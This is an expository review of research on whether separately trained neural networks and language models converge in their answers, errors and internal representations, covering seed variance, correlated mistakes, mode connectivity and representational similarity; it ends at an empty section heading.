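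Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic, not a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. One can estimate only this difference from early data. The growth rate is 0.3 both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, but the standard equations predict that infections will peak at 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second. If one fits β and D by gradient descent, the starting value of D determines the forecast.

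D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another big collection of photographs. They tested both sets on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Network and test images | Average error | Disagreement rate | Disagreement divided by error |
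|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

Two training runs of ResNet-50 disagreed three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, but they also made three times as many errors. Most of the extra disagreement could therefore come from the images being harder rather than from the runs having learned different rules.

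The spread of accuracies between runs is better evidence. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across runs. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the same photographs, accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If errors on the 50,000 test images were independent, the standard deviation would be less than 0.2 points, so some runs did cope better with pixelation. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs or on one kind of damage poorly predicted its accuracy on another kind of damage, so no group of runs was better in general.

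D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in several other applications. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on ordinary test images. The researchers also repeated BERT's original training five times and fine-tuned each resulting network 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The fine-tuned networks' ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some networks associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than other networks did. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

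D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which the first layer stays random and only the second learns. Two such networks with different first layers had the same error on familiar data. Yet the researchers could find a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error and barely affected the other's. But in the datasets with one dominant simple cue, a single small change to the inputs caused errors in every network.

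### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a task in which a network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the training data did not favour either rule. The unfamiliar test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as ")(", so the counting rule answers true for all of them and the nesting rule answers false.

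Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, using 15 combinations of starting weights and data order for each of 18 settings. Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The table shows how many models followed each rule on unfamiliar strings.

| Layers | Networks | Followed the counting rule on every string | Followed the nesting rule on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
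| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Many networks fell between these extremes. Some one-layer networks used a third rule on unfamiliar strings and answered true if the first bracket was an opening one. That rule would have failed on the training data, so they must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from an early stage of training.

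They also compared networks that had the same settings and differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of the data. In both cases, the largest difference in accuracy on the unfamiliar strings was more than 90 percentage points, and differences of at least 10 points were common. The two sources of randomness had similar effects, as they do on ordinary test images.

A network's attention heads partly indicated which rule it would follow on unfamiliar strings. Some heads in the deeper networks distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% gave the nesting rule's answer to more than half of the unfamiliar strings, but so did many networks without one.

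In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models learned to turn English statements into questions, which they could do with a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure. Every run had steady accuracy on familiar sentences. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between the two, so the rule these others appeared to have learned depended on when training stopped.

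### How far a seed can change robustness

Runs can also differ in how well their answers withstand small changes to familiar images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to search for a proof that no change of up to a given size in each pixel can alter the network's answer. The share of images with such a proof is the network's certified robustness.

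The networks' accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For changes of up to 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. In a similar experiment on detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.2 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

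Networks trained from different seeds do differ, but these figures exaggerate how much. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. Certified robustness also falls steeply as the size of the change grows, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the size of change a network can withstand, roughly a seventh of 0.007.

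Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves. For the digits, networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so picking the seed that did best on one set of images would be much less reliable.

Runs can also diverge when a network adapts to new images without labels. One common method adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this method with five random seeds on heavily blurred photographs. All five runs ended with almost the same average confidence, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

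### Do runs split when rival rules are equally simple?

These experiments suggest that runs agree on unfamiliar inputs when one rule is much simpler than the others, and disagree when the best rules are about equally simple. This is an inference from experiments with different tasks and networks, none of which varied the difference in simplicity step by step and counted how many runs learned each rule.

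By a rough calculation, separate runs would often learn different rules only if the rules' descriptions differed in length by a few bits at most. Suppose that two rules fit the training data perfectly and that each extra bit of description halves a rule's probability. If one rule is one bit longer, two thirds of runs learn the shorter one, and two runs learn the same rule 56% of the time. That figure rises to 80% for a difference of three bits and 99.8% for ten. More data of the same kind would not change these odds, because both rules would fit it perfectly too.

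The odds change quickly when one rule fits the data better. In the example with colour and shape, the gap between the two rules' totals grows by 0.2 bits with each example above or below the switching point of 5,000. The gap is under ten bits only within 50 examples of that point, so separate runs would almost never split between those rules. By this calculation, runs should split mainly between rules that fit the training data equally well and have almost the same length. Real networks are less sharply divided. Those that Marty and colleagues trained mixed the two cues near the switching point.

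Some of the evidence fits simplicity bias. The digit and the photograph predicted the label equally well in training, but all the networks used the digit. A rule for telling zeros from ones is far simpler than a rule for telling cars from trucks. One-layer transformers never learned the nesting rule, and all 60 that Li and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights followed the counting rule. In deeper transformers, which could learn either rule, the seed made a large difference.

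Other results from the bracket task fit the pattern less well. The nesting rule is the counting rule plus a further condition, so it takes longer to describe, and the networks also took longer to learn it. Yet two-layer transformers tended to follow the nesting rule, and the penalty on large weights strengthened that tendency. In three-layer transformers, the same penalty favoured the counting rule. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, and all of them gave the nesting rule's answer to more than 60% of the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings.

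That makes the pattern hard to test, because the argument is circular if the only evidence that a rule is simple for a network is that most runs learn it. One solution would be to measure separately how many bits each rule requires, as Marty and colleagues did with colours and digits. Researchers could train networks on brackets that follow only one of the rules, estimate the bits required for each rule at each depth, and use those estimates to predict how often runs will split.

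*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds of small language models on 34 points of grammar under 96 training conditions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The few larger gaps tended to be on points that the models had learned less well, with average accuracies of about 75% in two cases. Rival rules of similar simplicity could cause these gaps, but seeds also have more room to differ on anything they have only partly learned.

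## Do language models trained separately give the same answers?

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities determine which option it picks in a multiple-choice test and what it writes in reply to a question. Some researchers have compared copies of one language model that differ only in their random seed, while others have compared models from different companies, which differ in data, size and training method. Similarities between models from different companies are more surprising, but also harder to explain.

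### Fifty training runs of one family

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens, for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. The seed determined the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

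With two exceptions, runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their answers to individual questions were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a test has four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from both runs being right, because kappa, unlike error consistency, does not correct for accuracy.

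Accuracy improved mostly after step 1,000, so the runs agreed most before they had learned much. The researchers suspect that models at this stage default to the same wrong answer.

The two exceptions were both 410-million-parameter runs. Their training loss had spikes, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. A statistical model that sorted each run's checkpoints into five stages, using only properties of the weights, showed these runs departing from the usual sequence long before their test scores got worse. But it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. An unlucky seed can spoil a run, but that is a different problem from two normal runs giving different answers.

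An older collection, the MultiBERTs, contains 25 copies of BERT trained from scratch with different seeds, whereas the hundred copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all started from the same trained network. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that in collections like this, changing the seed for the original training changes answers on a task less than changing the seed for fine-tuning. However, measures of social bias do shift with the original seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues also explain that such experiments rarely use large models because training them takes so much computation. When another group trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each copy took about 15,000 GPU hours.

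### Drifting apart while improving

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Pythia runs to track how much the predictions of models with different seeds differed throughout training. For each context (the text so far), they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two seeds' next-token probabilities and averaged it over pairs of seeds. They define convergence as the negative of this average, so a more negative value means that the predictions differ more. They then averaged convergence over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, using five seeds of each model size.

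Earlier studies mostly correlated the probabilities that two models give to the words that actually occur. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this correlation can mislead. Two untrained models both give nearly the same probability to every token, but their correlation is close to zero because the small differences are noise. Two models that ignore context and differ only in how strongly they favour common words would correlate almost perfectly, even though their probabilities differ.

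With the divergence measure, training fell into four phases.

| Phase | Steps | What the models do | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Give every token about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | About 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Falls steeply |
| Sharp divergence | About 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context | Rises steeply |
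| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Use context better | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models |

The sharp divergence ended within the first 1.4% of training. Each model's loss fell throughout, so the models diverged while they were getting better at predicting text.

For example, suppose two models see only two contexts, "The capital of France is" and "Two plus two makes". At first, both give the right next word a probability of 10% in each context and put the other 90% on the same common word. Then one model learns the capital and raises the right word to 90%, while the other does the same for the sum. Each model's average loss falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7, but the divergence between them rises from zero to 2.5 bits. Once both have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.15 bits and the divergence is zero again.

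On this reading, the seeds are so alike at step 256 because none of them uses context yet, so they make the same errors. By step 2,000, each has corrected a different subset of them.

The early peak in similarity is also some of the better evidence that learning simple things first makes runs alike. Accuracy cannot explain the peak, because the models were still poor predictors. Gradient descent learns simple statistics such as word frequencies early, and these are nearly the same regardless of how the documents are shuffled. But the similarity lasted only until the models began to learn something more complicated.

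In the last phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had been before it. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend inside the Pythia models, where its measure of how closely attention patterns agree between seeds rises from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.94 at 410 million. Reconvergence starts at the same time as induction heads appear. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the evidence so far shows only that the two happen at the same time.

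Reconvergence was also uneven across words. Models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", "she" and "of". On rare tokens their predictions ended further apart than those of untrained models, and they were less similar on nouns, adjectives and verbs than on function words. In the 410-million-parameter models, divergence on nouns ended at or above its starting level, while most verb forms converged more. Divergence was low on tokens that a trained model predicted almost with certainty, but above one bit of surprisal (a probability below one half), it changed little as tokens became harder to predict.

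The Pythia models showed the same broad pattern when they had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their learning rate rises during the early steps, which may affect when the phases begin and end. The MultiBERT models have no saved checkpoints between the untrained network and step 20,000, which is too late to show the first two phases, but they do diverge and then slowly reconverge.

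The slow reconvergence does not necessarily make runs give the same answer more often. On the science questions, agreement between Pythia runs stayed flat after training step 10,000, even though the larger models' probabilities on ordinary text were becoming more similar across runs.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Any two accurate models agree on most questions, so comparisons of different companies' models usually focus on mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. Their wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and harder questions, most with ten options,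 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM after controlling for the other factors in the analysis. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. The published coefficients also imply that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but such a close match seems more likely to come from a common origin than from convergence.

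Picking wrong options at random is a weak baseline, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If the three wrong options on a question account for 70%, 20% and 10% of all mistakes, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Chance agreement would then be close to the 60% on HELM. The wording of the question may be enough to explain why different models favor the same wrong options.

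*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to multiple-choice tests with a measure called CAPA, which keeps the same formula but uses the models' probabilities. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that put the same average probability on the right option as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If both models put 70% on the right one of four options on average, the expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would give a score, κ, of (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

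They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Average similarity rose with accuracy, so more capable models made more similar mistakes even after the correction.

κ also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models that put 70% on the right option and 10% on each of the others, on every question, have an observed agreement of 0.52 and a κ of zero. If they were fully certain of their answers, right on 70% of questions and giving the same wrong answers on the rest, κ would be 1. A rise in κ could therefore partly reflect growing confidence. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

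### How much is just difficulty?

Even a correction for accuracy doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose that half the questions in a yes/no test are easy and half are hard, and that two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Each has an accuracy of 70%, so the usual formula gives an expected agreement of 58%. If their errors are independent within each half, they agree on 70.5% of the questions, and the extra 12.5 points come entirely from the difference in difficulty between the halves.

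*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data using a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that language model j gets item i right is Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ). θⱼ is the language model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Adding the difficulty term dᵢ greatly reduced the excess agreement between language models, and for some pairs it turned a strongly positive correlation slightly negative.

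But researchers estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models in a study share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by training 40 random forests, a method based on decision trees, to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed to have no excess agreement when analysed by themselves, but it appeared once the researchers added other kinds of model, for which different cases were hard. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

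They leave the HELM result open because its models may be too similar for the analysis to identify what they share. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, two clusters remained that matched the models' developers and families better than any subject matter, so difficulty does not explain all of the similarity there. Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with accuracy. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how similar models are and the other concerns how similarity changes with accuracy.

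Whether to subtract difficulty depends on the question. Jordan's image classifiers shared about 62% of their mistakes, but their errors were almost independent once each photograph's difficulty was taken into account. Subtracting difficulty would therefore leave almost no excess agreement between them. An engineer who wants a second model as a backup needs independent errors, and should care about both the shared mistakes and the excess agreement. If the question is whether training runs learn similar functions, difficulty with the same inputs is itself a similarity, and subtracting it removes part of what needs explaining.

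Other recent results also depend on the baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes/no questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happen and two forecasters choose unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors correlate at about 0.86. The reported correlations alone therefore do not show that the models reason alike.

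*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) controlled for difficulty and still found an average correlation of 0.84 between the top-scoring models' deviations, but it covered only ten models and 62 questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for shared patterns of error among 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and that pattern depended on a single small model.

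### The river of time

Open-ended requests have no right answer, so models cannot agree on them just by being accurate. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. To compare two replies, they used a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then scored how similar the two lists were, with 1 for a perfect match.

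The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Replies from a single model were also repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The 50 most similar replies to each request came from about eight different models on average.

For comparison, replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a better baseline. They compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These replies already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic, format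 and length.

Some repetition was still evident after this test. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original experiments. But that experiment compared replies from the same model. For replies from different models, the lowest average score, 0.71, is no higher than different ideas would produce, though the highest, 0.82, is well above that level.

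Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated that the 50 most similar replies would come from about 22 models if nothing in a reply indicated which model wrote it. If every model had a style entirely its own, all 50 would come from one model. The actual figure was eight, which is closer to one than to 22.

The models do often compare time to a river. The comparison appeared in 80.5% of 750 replies from 15 more recent models, and in 90.2% of the replies from 43 of the original ones. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of their human volunteers' replies. Without that human baseline, the models' preference for the river could mean either that they have collapsed onto one idea or that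 they have accurately learned what people write.

### Likeness without simplicity

The second possibility matters for the argument about simplicity bias. A language model's training loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of the next token in its training text. Two models that reached this minimum on the same text would assign the same probabilities in every context that occurs in it, whether or not training favoured simple functions.

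Models that come close to the minimum loss must also make similar predictions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much they can differ. If a model's divergence from the true probabilities in some context is 0.02 nats, its probability for any token is off by at most 0.1 (the square root of half the divergence), so two such models can differ by at most 0.2. If both improve to 0.0002 nats, the limit falls to 0.02. Some convergence between ever larger and better-trained models therefore follows from their success at prediction alone. This argument doesn't apply to contexts that the text does not contain, since the loss there doesn't affect training.

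It also applies less well to chatbots. Companies train these further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, and a model that has learned to give the highest-rated answer no longer has to match the variety of human writing. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially among models with this further training. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's outputs varied less than its training data, and the gap was larger after training on human ratings.

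Jiang and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, overlapping data and training on text that other models wrote, but did not test either. Text from other models could explain much of the similarity between today's commercial models, but it can't explain much of the similarity between Pythia runs, because the Pile dates from 2020, before chatbot text was common on the web.

### Separating the causes

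Changing one of these causes at a time can separate their effects. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, changed the architecture by training a transformer, a recurrent network called RWKV and a state-space model called Mamba, with six seeds each. For each seed, all three architectures saw the same text in the same order. From training step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models, even with different architectures, gave to a large set of words correlated at 0.93 or more.

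So the choice of architecture made little difference, at least early in training. The models were trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of what the Pythia models received. The three could be alike because the data determine what they learn or because they share a similar simplicity bias, and the experiment can't show which. The correlation may also make the models look more alike than they are. Across their full set of models, Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variation in word probabilities with three simple properties: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Two models that both track word frequency will correlate strongly even if they differ in subtler ways.

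Chang and colleagues trained models on 25 different data collections, with three seeds for each, and then gave every model the same safety training. They measured how often each model complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests. Across these requests, the compliance rates of two models from the same original training run were correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained on the same data with different seeds, and to 0.779 when the data also differed, so sharing the same data made separate runs only slightly more alike. Much of the remaining similarity could come from the architecture or the safety training, which all the models shared.

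The two experiments and the comparisons between companies did not change the strength of the simplicity bias. The most relevant evidence comes from other kinds of network. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in small networks, but their results do not show how often two runs then matched. Somepalli and colleagues found that steering image classifiers towards flat solutions increased the similarity between runs, for some classifiers, by more than it increased their accuracy.

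A similar experiment on language models would need a setting that makes their functions simpler or more complex, perhaps the type of unit, which Teney and colleagues varied in an untrained GPT-2. Researchers could train ten seeds at each of several settings on the same text, then measure how much the seeds diverge on ordinary text and on prompts where two rules that fit the training data give different answers. If simplicity makes runs alike, seeds should diverge less at settings with a stronger simplicity bias, at least when one rule is clearly simpler than the other. The models compared would need to have equal loss, because changing the units can also make a model worse at predicting text, and worse models can disagree more for that reason alone.

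## Do separate runs build the same representations and algorithms?

Two networks can give the same answers while working differently inside. Suppose a network turns each input into a pair of numbers, its representation, and the final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Three inputs have the representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input is closer to the second than to the third. Multiplying the first number in every pair by 4 and dividing that number's weight by 4 leaves every output unchanged, but the representations become (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the first input is now closer to the third. Conversely, networks with identical representations can give different answers if their final layers differ.

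Runs that agree on test data therefore may or may not process their inputs in the same way. To find out, researchers have compared runs' weights, their internal activity and, for a few small tasks, the whole procedure that turns an input into an answer.

### Lining up the weights

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the function a network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings and ResNet-50 has about 10^55109. Two runs therefore have practically no chance of ending with the same ordering.

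This makes it misleading to compare or average raw weights. If one network detects vertical edges with its first neuron and horizontal edges with its second, and another network does the opposite, averaging their weights gives two neurons that detect neither kind of edge well. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other before mixing them. One of their methods matches neurons by their weights alone. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is intractable in general, so the method improves one layer at a time until the ordering stops changing. This takes seconds.

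They then tested networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights. Each has weights (1 − λ)A + λB, where A and B are the original networks' weights and λ runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the average loss of the two original networks. If the barrier is zero, the original networks are linearly connected.

After reordering, the barrier disappeared for networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it shrank as the networks got wider and vanished for very wide ResNets, but not for ones of ordinary width. On ImageNet, reordering removed only 67% of it. *Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that these successes needed networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Where a barrier remains, some other ordering might still remove it, since nobody can check them all.

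Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee that solutions can be connected, and they attribute the connection to a bias in SGD towards certain kinds of solutions. A simplicity bias could have this effect, but they did not measure how simple the solutions were, and they left explaining the mechanism to future work.

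Linearly connected networks need not compute the same function. On the digits, some mixtures had a lower test loss than either original, which could not happen if reordering had made the two networks identical. In another experiment, two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. One trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the other trained on the remaining examples. Their mixture also had a lower test loss than either network, although it was not more accurate.

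Transformers have further symmetries. An attention head computes how strongly one position in a text should draw on another by multiplying a "query" by a "key", so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights doesn't change the result. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) took such symmetries into account and found the first linear paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the approach to larger models, using gradient descent to find the transformations of both models that gave the lowest loss along the line between them. The table shows the barriers for pairs of Pythia language models.

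| Parameters | No alignment | Matching by weights | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

With a barrier of 6.28, the worst mixture typically gives the correct next token about 1/530 of the probability that the original models give it, compared with about 84% with a barrier of 0.18. Each transformation leaves its model's function unchanged, so the alignment cannot make the two models' functions more alike. It can only reveal a similarity that is not apparent from the raw weights. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may explain the difference.

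### Two groups of fine-tuned models

Barriers can also separate networks that started from the same trained weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT. The copies scored similarly on ordinary examples but very differently on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on the swapped sentences and the five that did worst, and mixed them in pairs. Mixtures of two good copies or two poor ones had a low loss on ordinary examples. Mixtures of a good copy and a poor one had a higher loss, known as a barrier, even though both originals did well on those examples. When the researchers grouped all the copies by the barriers between them, the larger group tended to use sentence structure and the smaller one only the words. Copies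 of BERT fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions also fell into groups that handled rearranged sentences differently.

The groups formed during fine-tuning. As training continued, copies near the middle of either group moved further in, while copies near the edge of the smaller group sometimes drifted towards the larger one. A run's final strategy therefore depended partly on its position early in training.

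Flatness poorly predicted which strategy a copy used. Flat solutions take fewer bits to describe, so this is some evidence that simplicity, at least in that sense, did not determine which group a copy ended up in. Juneja and colleagues also report that the groups differ somewhat in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the split is not limited to unusual sentences. The two groups would still answer differently even if some reordering of neurons could remove the barrier.

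### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Comparing weights requires two networks with the same architecture, but researchers can compare the representations of any two networks that process the same inputs. Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of people who see only the shadows of real things, and they compared a photograph and its caption to two shadows of the same event.

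"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 image models and found that the models that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. It also compared image models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more like those of the image models.

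Huh and colleagues proposed three causes: the number of tasks a network must solve, the greater capacity of large networks, and simplicity bias. They argue that without a preference for simple fits, a network with a billion parameters could represent dogs in some needlessly complicated way of its own. All three causes would make larger and more capable networks more alike, so finding that they are more alike does not show which cause is responsible.

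Their mathematical argument for convergence doesn't use simplicity at all. It concerns networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. For an ideal network of this kind, the similarity between two representations is, up to a constant, the logarithm of

P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)),

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If two things each have a probability of 10% and occur together 4% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, these ratios would be the same for images as for captions, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. The convergence in this argument comes from the data and the training objective.

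Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, so the representations of captions and images cannot match exactly. In a preliminary test, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave a closer match.

### Comparing neighbours and comparing kernels

Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. They give two networks the same inputs and, for each input, find the ten others whose representations lie closest to it in each network. The score is the share of those ten neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. When they compared image and language models, the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, though chance alone would give about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity with some noise or large differences that still need explaining.

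Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes all the similarities into account. The kernel of a representation is a table with the similarity of every pair of inputs, calculated by multiplying their representations entry by entry and adding up the products. After centring the tables so that only differences from the average count, one computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖).

Here K and L are the two tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

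CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can disagree. Suppose one network represents four inputs by the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6, and another represents them by 0, 1, 3 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but CKA is only about 0.80. Conversely, if two networks sort inputs into the same two distant clusters but arrange the members of each cluster differently, CKA is close to 1 even though the networks share few neighbours.

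### The dispute of 2026

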